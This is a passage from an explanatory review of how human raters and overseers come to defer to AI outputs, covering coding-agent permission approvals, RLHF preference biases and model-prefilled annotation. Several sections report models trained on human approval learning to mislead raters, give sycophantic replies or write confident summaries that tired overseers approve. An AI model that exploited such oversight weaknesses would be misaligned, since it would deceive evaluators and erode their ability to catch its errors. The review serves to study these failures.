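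People may also defer because they miscalculate. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues suggest that people neglect base rates, or how common something is. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and a safety tool flags 90% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 answers, it will correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. A rater who trusts every flag because the tool catches 90% of harmful answers will be wrong on about two-thirds of the flagged answers.

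Mikhaylova and colleagues also criticise the common advice to match reliance to accuracy, for example by accepting 80% of the suggestions of a system that is right 80% of the time. People need to know which suggestions to reject. On yes-or-no questions, someone who chose which 80% to accept at random would be right only 68% of the time.

Even a rater who calculates correctly can be a poor overseer. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and a rater working alone is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the rater does no worse on the questions that the model gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, the average outcome is:

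| | Rater right | Rater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 63 | 27 |
| Model wrong | 7 | 3 |

The rater and the model disagree on 34 questions, and the model is right on 27 of them, or 79%. A rater who wants to be right as often as possible, and has no other clue, should therefore always accept the model's answer, which gives 90 correct verdicts rather than 70. But that rater catches none of the model's ten errors, while a rater who ignores the model's answers catches seven and wrongly flags 27 correct answers.

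A rater who can tell which questions they know well can do better than the model alone or their own judgment alone. If the model is right 90% of the time, they should overrule it when their own answer is more than 90% likely to be right. This threshold rises as the model improves, reaching 99% for a model that is right 99% of the time, so a sensible rater will challenge fewer of a better model's errors.

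Oversight may still need the rater who judges independently, because that rater's verdict need not be final. An expert could review the 34 disagreements and, if the expert is always right, correct seven of the ten errors. Reviewing 34 questions chosen at random would find only 3.4 errors on average. Even without an expert, the false alarms are worth accepting if a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm (27 false alarms divided by 7 errors caught is 3.9). That could easily be true if the error is a security flaw, but not if it is a clumsy sentence.

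Independent verdicts also show whether the model is getting worse. In the example, the rater agrees with the model 66% of the time. If the model's accuracy fell to 80%, agreement would fall to 62%, and a developer with enough ratings could detect the change. A rater who always defers would agree 100% of the time both before and after the drop. If used as training data, that rater's verdicts would only repeat the model's own answers.

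In practice, the rater's errors are seldom independent of the model's. A question that misleads the model may well mislead the rater too, and then the rater catches fewer than seven in ten of the model's errors.

### Telling the three apart

The three accounts make different predictions about what should change the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts.

| What changes | Lapse of attention | Anchoring | Deference |
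|---|---|---|---|
| More time on task | More errors slip through as the session goes on | No change expected | No change, unless tiredness makes checking harder |
| A better track record for the model | The rater looks less closely | Little change, since even a random number can anchor | The rater accepts more answers unchecked |
| Rarer errors | The rater misses a larger share of them | Little change | The rater accepts a larger share, if they know errors are rare |
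| The rater answers before seeing the model's answer | Little change in a long, dull session | Less pull towards the model's answer | The rater still switches to the model's answer afterwards |
| Extra time to check each item | Little help if the rater's mind is elsewhere | More adjustment away from a wrong answer | Helps only if checking becomes easier or more worthwhile |

The most useful test for separating anchoring from deference is to have raters write down an answer before they see the model's. The model can't have influenced that first answer, but a rater may still have good reason to abandon it after seeing the model's. The model's track record and error frequency are less informative, because lapses of attention and deference should both increase as the model improves.

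The evidence on extra time is mixed, which fits the table. Rastogi and colleagues' participants rejected more false predictions when they had longer. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments. Of the seven measures Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results give little reason to expect slower rating to prevent every kind of lapse.

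### When rating becomes monitoring

Someone rating a few difficult answers judges each one separately. Rating becomes monitoring when nearly every item is acceptable and approval becomes routine. This can happen with a long queue of mostly good outputs or with an AI agent that repeatedly asks permission to act.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement about the company's coding agent, reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented. The 97% doesn't show that people approve without reading, since most requests were probably harmless. People may also reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is unsafe.

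In a controlled test, an outside firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that classifier, and the testers were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Still, it is hard to attribute the low refusal rate to the difficulty of checking, because the danger was visible in the request itself.

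The decline over the session fits a lapse of attention and, to some extent, deference, since 50 harmless requests are evidence that the next will be harmless. Many users have openly chosen to defer, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting with all permission requests switched off.

Dissanayake and colleagues studied the same change of role in a laboratory. Thirty-six people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking people how sure they were would not have exposed most of the bad approvals.

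A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

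Participants improved over the session, though, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, whereas a vigilance decrement would have lowered the rate. Between the two halves, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, which may have persuaded them that checking was worthwhile. Practice could also explain the gain.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect oversight to get worse with prolonged use, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Constant requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. People who leave the work to an agent also get less practice at it, so they become less able to spot the agent's mistakes. This loss of skill makes deference more reasonable. In the worked example, if the rater's accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, the model would be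 right in 86% of disagreements instead of 79%.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people approve quickly. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever people approve actions without scrutinizing them carefully. Mitchell and colleagues argue for better working conditions and tools, but they do not report an experiment or show the loop operating in a trained agent. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. The improvement in Dissanayake and colleagues' second round suggests that people can adapt when they learn about their mistakes, but someone who approves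 an agent's actions all day may never find out which approvals were wrong.

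## Comparing two answers when no recommendation is shown

Much of the data used in RLHF comes from raters who say which of two answers they prefer without seeing a machine's recommendation. If those raters share a systematic error, it usually comes from how they respond to the answers, although some may have sought advice that the developer never sees.

### How a comparison works

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, describes a typical task. Participants read a query with two answers side by side. They used a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", to indicate which answer they would rather receive, and could add a note explaining their choice. The researchers discarded 151 of the 972 judgments, for reasons such as incomplete pairs and failed attention checks.

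Researchers usually shuffle the order of the answers too, because people may favour one side of the screen. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with real posts from a discussion platform, randomised the order for every pair and did not tell its 100 raters which answer came from a machine.

People are not very consistent in these choices. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. As with majority votes, random inconsistency does less damage than a bias that many raters share.

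Raters' ability to check the answers varies widely. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave its raters the correct answer and told them to consider length, fluency and politeness only to break ties. Commercial raters may have much less information. OnLabor (2023), a blog about work and labour law, summarised a Bloomberg report on the people who rated Google's chatbot. Their guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check" and told them to base ratings on their current knowledge or a quick web search. Some answers gave medicine doses, and raters said they had neither the background nor the time to check them.

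In a test for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons, even though they saw the supporting context for each question. In the other 57, they agreed with an automatic correctness score 41 times (72%). A language model produced that score, so some of the 16 disagreements may be the model's mistakes rather than the raters'.

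### Confidence, length and agreement

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared how much people liked an answer with the errors that other people found in it. One group of crowd workers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a refusal, a repetition or a false statement. Workers saw two answers at a time but scored each separately, so they did not have to choose between them. The models, which included Falcon 40B and Cohere's Command 52B, are long out of date.

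Refusing to answer lowered the scores most. False statements and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less. This suggests that raters give accuracy too little weight, but the method may exaggerate the problem. The workers who marked errors missed some of the false statements, and unreliable marks weaken the measured link between errors and scores.

Simple inattention does not explain the result. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and workers scored these below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But workers also rated them as less factually accurate, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an overall impression of an answer, which influences how they judge the details.

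In a further experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowd workers underestimated the rate of false statements, especially in assertive answers. They reported more false statements in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Across all the answers, assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68, which doesn't show whether confidence made answers seem better or better answers seemed more confident.

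In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models side by side in 2025 without knowing which was which. The models were mostly versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. If two replies were otherwise equally attractive, the one that was 100 characters longer would be chosen about 61% of the time.

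Kirk and colleagues also had another AI model grade the replies for several traits on scales from 1 to 10. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) was associated with 2.25 extra points on participants' 100-point rating scale. Each extra point for specific, concrete content was associated with 4.88 extra points, so participants also rewarded useful content.

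Taking clear positions rather than hedging made no difference to the ratings, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for confidence. However, a clear opinion is not quite the same as an authoritative tone, and Hosking and colleagues' correlation did not adjust for other qualities of the answers. Many of Kirk and colleagues' conversations were also about values, controversies or feelings, where a person who prefers agreement has not necessarily overlooked an error.

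### Length and expert judgment

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge answers to realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. When the lawyers compared two answers, they preferred the one intended to be better 67% of the time. When they scored answers against a detailed checklist instead, the one intended to be better scored higher only 54% of the time, with ties counted as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for comparisons and 4.7 minutes for checklist scoring.

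But the higher-quality answers also tended to be longer. To test how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the lower-quality answers so that the longer answer in each pair became the shorter one. Lawyers who had already taken part then judged 300 of these altered pairs. The researchers estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the original preference for better answers, measured by how much more often than chance those answers were chosen.

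That figure depends on the assumptions that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that other differences have the same effect in both cases. Let *l* be the effect of length and *q* the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. The better answer wins 50 + *q* + *l* per cent of the time when it is longer and 50 + *q* − *l* per cent when it is shorter. Half the gap between these rates is *l*, and the share due to length is *l*/(*q* + *l*).

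As an illustration, applying this to the overall 67% attributes about 11 points of the 17-point advantage to length and 6 to everything else. The lawyers would then choose the better answer only about 45% of the time when it was the shorter one, slightly favouring the worse answer.

The assumption could easily fail. A longer regenerated answer may also cover more of the relevant law, which would shrink *q* in the altered pairs and make the calculation overstate the effect of length. Yang and colleagues also warn that length may be part of quality in legal work, where a good answer often must address exceptions. Their result shows how closely the lawyers' choices followed length, but not that the lawyers were wrong to prefer longer answers.

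### How training enlarges a fixed weakness

Training a model to win raters' approval can lead them to approve more of its wrong answers, even if they become no more gullible. Suppose raters approve 30% of wrong answers that are plainly argued and 60% of those that cite invented statistics. If 10% of a model's wrong answers cite invented statistics and the rest are plainly argued, raters approve 33% of its wrong answers. If training then raises the share with invented statistics to 90%, raters approve 57%.

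Wen and colleagues looked for this effect by having people judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Besides the questions about long articles, they used a programming task. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program written by DeepSeek-Coder-7B solved a given problem, and they could run it on their own test cases.

In both tasks, people judged one output at a time, but one of the reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena's pairwise votes. In the programming task, training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

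| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Articles, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Raters tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on articles both times and spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, up from 540). But the programs written after RLHF were harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests, and wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

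In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far these results apply to normal training. They examined the code and found that it had cut the articles so short during training that, in roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the article. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded.

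Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with the full articles, the newer Llama 3.1 and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the articles again, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen as the reward rose. The cuts were therefore not the only cause of the original result. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because real raters also lack the time to read everything, but had not said so in their paper.

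The critics did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, although they found that its training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The increases in the table are still valid measurements of how people responded to these outputs, but they are now much weaker evidence that RLHF would produce such outputs when the model and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

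Kirk and colleagues' experiment shows a milder form of amplification. They trained two of their four models directly on ratings that people had given two years earlier, without a separate reward model. On average, the first replies from these two models were 71 characters longer than those from the other two, and their sycophancy scores were half a point higher on a ten-point scale. The replies were longer even though the answers in the training data were meant to be under 50 words. But longer and more flattering replies are not necessarily false, and the experiment did not measure whether people accepted more errors.

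### Advice that the developer does not see

A rater who works from home can paste both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. If the rater follows the chatbot's recommendation, the developer records it as a human preference.

Most measurements of chatbot use by crowd workers concern written answers rather than ratings. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used language models to write summaries, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones. They suspected participants of using AI if they admitted it, pasted outside text after copying the questions, or pasted text into every written answer.

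By this standard, 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk had used AI, compared with 8% (four of 50) on Prolific, a rival platform aimed at academic research. None of the 50 Prolific participants asked not to use AI seemed to have used it, but that difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used AI. Many participants gave one-word or irrelevant answers instead.

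These rates may not carry over to preference ratings. Xu and Malkin's main method would miss a rater who asks a chatbot for a verdict and then clicks "A", because the rater pastes nothing into the page. People may also be less tempted to use AI when they only need to click. On a multiple-choice question that tested whether participants had read the survey, suspected AI users were right 67.4% of the time and other participants 90.9%. Every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly, so many suspected users had probably clicked carelessly rather than asked a chatbot.

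Anonymous crowd workers may not be the only raters who use AI tools. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts to help train OpenAI's models reportedly lost their jobs for using them. The number of dismissals is a poor measure of how many ratings AI influenced, because agencies can dismiss only the people they catch.

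Following a chatbot's advice would not stop a rater from favouring replies for surface features such as length, and could add a bias towards certain positions on the screen. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play each participant and rank the same four models. Its choices favoured long and sycophantic replies about as much as people's did, but depended far more on where a reply appeared on the screen. Even when it read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, against 25% by chance. Newer models may do better.

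### Knowing or guessing which model wrote an answer

A model's name can also act as a recommendation. If raters know that answer A comes from the best-known model, they may choose it without reading much of either answer. Researchers therefore usually hide the names, but raters can still guess them. For example, a frequent user may recognise a model because its answers use certain headings or often end with a question.

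Kirk and colleagues asked participants which reply they preferred and which felt most tailored to them. The two choices matched in 79.4% of trials, compared with the 25% expected if they were unrelated. Participants may have liked a reply because they thought it came from a personalised model, or they may equally have assumed that the reply they liked best was the personalised one. *Too Good to Be Real?* similarly asked raters, on a single page, which answer looked more human and which they would endorse. The researchers told raters to treat the questions separately, but asking who wrote the answers may have made them think about authorship when they stated a preference.

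To measure how knowing the source affects ratings, researchers would need to show graders the same pairs of answers with true names, swapped names and no names. Direct evidence is scarce for preference ratings. Knowing the source could raise or lower an answer's rating, since the civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's third study followed a prediction less often when they believed it came from an algorithm.

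### Which of these effects are automation bias

Raters would probably favour long, confident or flattering answers from people too, so these preferences are better described as ordinary reliance on surface cues than as automation bias. But neither Hosking and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues varied who raters thought had written the answers, so some extra trust in machines may also contribute.

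A rater who follows a chatbot's wrong verdict on a pair of answers shows automation bias in the full sense and makes a commission error, even though the developer never offered the verdict. Choosing an answer because of its model's name is less clear-cut. It is automation bias if the rater treats the name as a reason to skip checking, but a rater who simply likes the brand has a different bias.

Wen and colleagues showed raters a recommendation in only one of their two tasks. In the article task, raters who accepted a wrong answer that the model recommended made commission errors, as in the open-access case. The programming students received no verdict and ran tests before deciding. When a wrong program passed, the students had checked it, but their tests were too weak to reveal the error.

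Developers may be able to prevent automation bias in paired comparisons by hiding model names and stopping raters from using chatbots, but a rater who cannot check the facts will still be drawn to the longer or more confident answer.

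## Reviewing labels that a model has already filled in

Pre-annotation gives raters a recommendation from the start, unlike a comparison of two answers. Linguists adopted the method long before language models existed. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the builders of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with grammatical labels, concluded in 1993 that correcting a program's labels was much faster than labeling from scratch and gave better and more consistent results. Projects in German, French, Arabic and many other languages then worked the same way.

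### How far suggestions move the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the method on a task with few clear right answers. They hired 410 crowd workers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five workers read each excerpt and ticked any of 20 labels that applied, such as "getting back to normal" as a reason for a health decision. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

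One group worked without help, and three groups saw labels from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The first saw them under the excerpt in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw them highlighted among the answer options. Another group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. The researchers repeated the comparison between a plain list and no help using conversations from Boston.

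The suggestions did not save time. Workers without help averaged 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, while the aided groups averaged between 66 and 91 seconds. The aided workers had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on simple questions that tested their understanding.

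GPT-4's suggestions changed the workers' labels a great deal. Workers without help chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed, while workers who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. Unaided workers applied the label for people who based health decisions on data to 4 of the 200 excerpts. Workers who saw the plain list from GPT-4 applied it to 19. A health department that used the second set of labels would conclude that data mattered far more to these residents than one that used the first.

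These figures measure how much GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labels. They can't measure over-reliance, because there was no expert answer key to show which suggestions were wrong. Even unaided workers often disagreed about the labels, and GPT-4 may have drawn attention to themes that people had overlooked.

### Why a model scores well on labels it helped to make

The same change in labels makes the models look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are in the answer key with the share of the key's labels that the model applies. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when the key came from unaided workers. Each model averaged 0.79 when the key came from workers who had seen that model's suggestions. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for the label on health education and support from community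 organisations, but stayed at 0.81 for the label on life after the pandemic.

The models' answers were the same in both tests, and only the answer key had changed. Each error that a reviewer misses stays in the key and counts as a correct answer for the model that made it. Suppose a model labels items "yes" or "no" and gets a share *p* of them right. A reviewer keeps a share *a* of the right labels and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones. The model's score against the reviewed labels is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). This score is perfect if the reviewer accepts every label, and it is higher than the model's true accuracy, *p*, whenever the reviewer misses more errors than they introduce.

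The distortion can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A labels 100 items and gets 80 right. The reviewer keeps all 80 and corrects half of the 20 errors, so model A scores 90% against the reviewed labels. Model B is right on 85 of the same items, including 8 of the 10 where the reviewer missed model A's error. Those 8 right answers are scored as wrong, and model B's errors on the other 2 are scored as right. Model B therefore scores 79%, although it got more items right than model A.

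Berzak and colleagues found this kind of distortion. Five MIT students, who had each already labelled about 800 sentences, worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each word, they marked its word class, the word it depended on and the grammatical relation between the two. The researchers made three answer keys. For the first, one student labelled each sentence from scratch and a second student corrected the result. For the other two, students corrected the output of a program, the Turbo parser for one key and the RBG parser for the other. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels they were correcting. The form also required them to act on every word, so they could not approve a line by skipping it.

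The table shows the percentage of words for which each program gave both the right link and the right relation, according to each key.

| Answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs scored equally well on the human key, but each beat the other by more than three points on the key made from its own output. Each also scored higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human key. Both programs were trained on the same sentences and gave many of the same labels, so a reviewer who approved one program's label often approved the other's too.

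A higher score would be justified if the programs had helped the students find better labels. To test this, the researchers had the student who had not worked on a sentence rank the competing labels, again without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the human key to the program-based keys in 57% to 64% of disagreements. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one program proposed, judges preferred the human alternative 74% to 85% of the time. When both programs had proposed the label, they did so 52% to 58% of the time. Reviewers had therefore approved many errors that only one program made, but the labels that both programs proposed were nearly as good as the human ones.

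Schroeder and colleagues' two models also produced similar labels. Llama scored 0.62 with GPT-4's labels as the answer key, well above what either model scored against the unaided workers. Perhaps both models classified the conversations differently from people, or the unaided workers' labels were inconsistent. It is hard to say how much of the rise to 0.79 was undeserved without expert labels or blind judges like those in Berzak and colleagues' study.

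### Which errors reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers in the United States check greenhouse gas figures against ten tables from company reports, a task with definite right answers. Workers saw a table with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. "Scope" refers to whether the emissions come from a company's own operations, the energy it buys, or the rest of its supply chain. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without using an AI, and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with similar tables.

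People caught some kinds of errors far more often than others. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, which belonged to another year or scope. A reviewer can find both by comparing the statement with the table. People caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which figures count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

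The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused, and the 31% should not be attributed to trust in the AI. One of the ten statements was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, and most rejected the AI's correct figure. Many evidently did not understand the harder tables, whatever the AI suggested. With only ten tables, the rate for each kind of error also depends on very few examples.

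The researchers varied three things to see what would make people check more carefully. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected the AI's figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. For half, the first three figures were all wrong, and for the rest they were all right. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 in basic pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

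The three early errors made no difference to how people judged the later figures, which is surprising if reviewers decide how much to check from the model's track record. But three tables are a short record, and participants who missed the early errors had no reason to think less of the AI. The bonus made no difference either, but in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer paid more. The bonus here went to only one participant in ten, and it could not help people who lacked the necessary knowledge.

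The extra typing had a weaker effect than the paper's abstract suggests, which is that requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who had to enter a correct value rejected fewer figures overall, including fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to mark a figure as wrong. The requirement had no effect on accuracy in a statistical model that controlled for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people want stronger evidence before they objected, a shift similar to the one seen in people who search for rare targets. This could still harm oversight, because a missed error may do more harm than a needless correction.

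Beck and colleagues found a clearer pattern in people's attitudes. Participants who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. But this is a correlation, and it covers only the 1,230 of 2,784 participants whose attitudes the researchers had surveyed a week earlier. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, and the scoring favoured rejection. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. If only one label in 20 were wrong, sceptics might still catch more errors, but their needless corrections could easily make them less accurate overall.

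### When agreement stops being a sign of quality

Without an answer key, researchers often judge labels by how well raters agree. People who work separately seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement suggests they are right. This reasoning fails when the raters have all seen the same suggestion. Two raters who each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, will agree on 68% of the questions. If both instead copy a model that is right 70% of the time, they will agree on every question, but their accuracy will fall to 70%.

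Schroeder and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five workers rose from 8% when they had no help to 38% when the interface highlighted those labels. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), people labelled one set of social media comments about housing without help, then corrected a language model's labels on a second set. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar change between the two sets, so the comments themselves are unlikely to be responsible. Practice may still explain some of the extra agreement, since the round with suggestions always came second.

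A model's labels can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists analysed interviews about AI policy in India. Each labelled one interview by topic without help and another with suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels match no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they match completely. The experts' agreement with GPT-4 was 0.44 when they had not seen its labels and 0.72 when they had. Each interview had one expert who saw suggestions and one who did not, and the expert who saw them always agreed more closely with GPT-4.

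An earlier stage, in which the specialists drew up the list of topics, illustrates a risk of omission errors. Two of them started from a list made by GPT-4, and two worked without one. The aided pair mostly merged or deleted the model's topics instead of adding their own, and ended with 12 topics, compared with 27 for the unaided pair. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance. But with so few people, much of the difference between the pairs may come from the individuals.

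Unlike the crowd workers, these experts worked faster with suggestions, covering 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert whose work was interrupted. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, report a smaller saving for experts extracting event details from news articles, who adopted 60% of the AI's suggestions and needed 25% less time. Time saved is hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy, because a reviewer can save time by typing less or by reading less closely.

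A model's suggestions can make labels more varied. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) studied labels from FrameNet, a database that links words to the kinds of situation they describe, such as buying or cooking. People who corrected a language model's labels used a greater variety of these categories than people who worked without the model. The model may suggest a reading that would not have occurred to the rater, which widens the range of labels even if it also pulls raters towards the model's labels.

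Careful reviewers can also adjust to the quality of the labels they are given. In *Pre-annotation Matters* (Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, 2025), two of the researchers corrected grammatical labels for texts in an Alsatian dialect. Both were native speakers with master's degrees in linguistics. The labels came from several tools, including the language model Mistral Large, and the two usually started from different tools' output for the same sentence. They changed more labels from the weaker tools than from the better ones, and the researchers concluded that the two had not accepted the suggestions uncritically.

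But their figures also show a slight bias towards the tools' suggestions. After each batch, the two annotators discussed their labels and agreed on a final version. That version differed from Mistral's suggestions on 11% of word classes, while the annotators working separately had changed only 7% and 8%. The same was true of the word classes from all the other tools. Each annotator had evidently missed some errors that were then found in discussion. Starting from different suggestions probably helped, because it made a tool's error more likely to show up as a disagreement. If both had started from the same output, they could have missed the same error and had nothing to discuss, and a majority vote would not have removed it either.

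### Whether it matters that a machine made the suggestion

Reviewers might follow a suggestion because a machine made it, or simply because it is already there. The students in Berzak and colleagues' study did not know which labels came from a program, so trust in machines cannot explain their results. The workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study accepted similar shares of GPT-4's labels whether or not the heading mentioned AI. Both results suggest that anchoring on a visible answer explains much of reviewers' tendency to follow suggestions.

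Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's answers to an exercise, a list that marked each of five parts as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers chose at random whether to attribute the grade to a colleague or to an AI. Some teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw only one correct part, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grades.

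Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. Their own grades were on average 1.58 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.38 points when the suggestion seemed to come from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. Without the adjustment, the difference is 14%. For the lenient grade, the gap was 1.81 points with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague's, which is not a significant difference. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction as large as the one for harsh grades.

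Teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague, but that difference was small compared with the error that remained in either case. The harsh grade was 3 points from the fair one. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it corrected only a little over half of that error on average, even though the list of correct and incorrect parts made the fair grade easy to work out. Some of the remaining error may reflect teachers' own ideas about grading, since no group graded the work without a suggestion.

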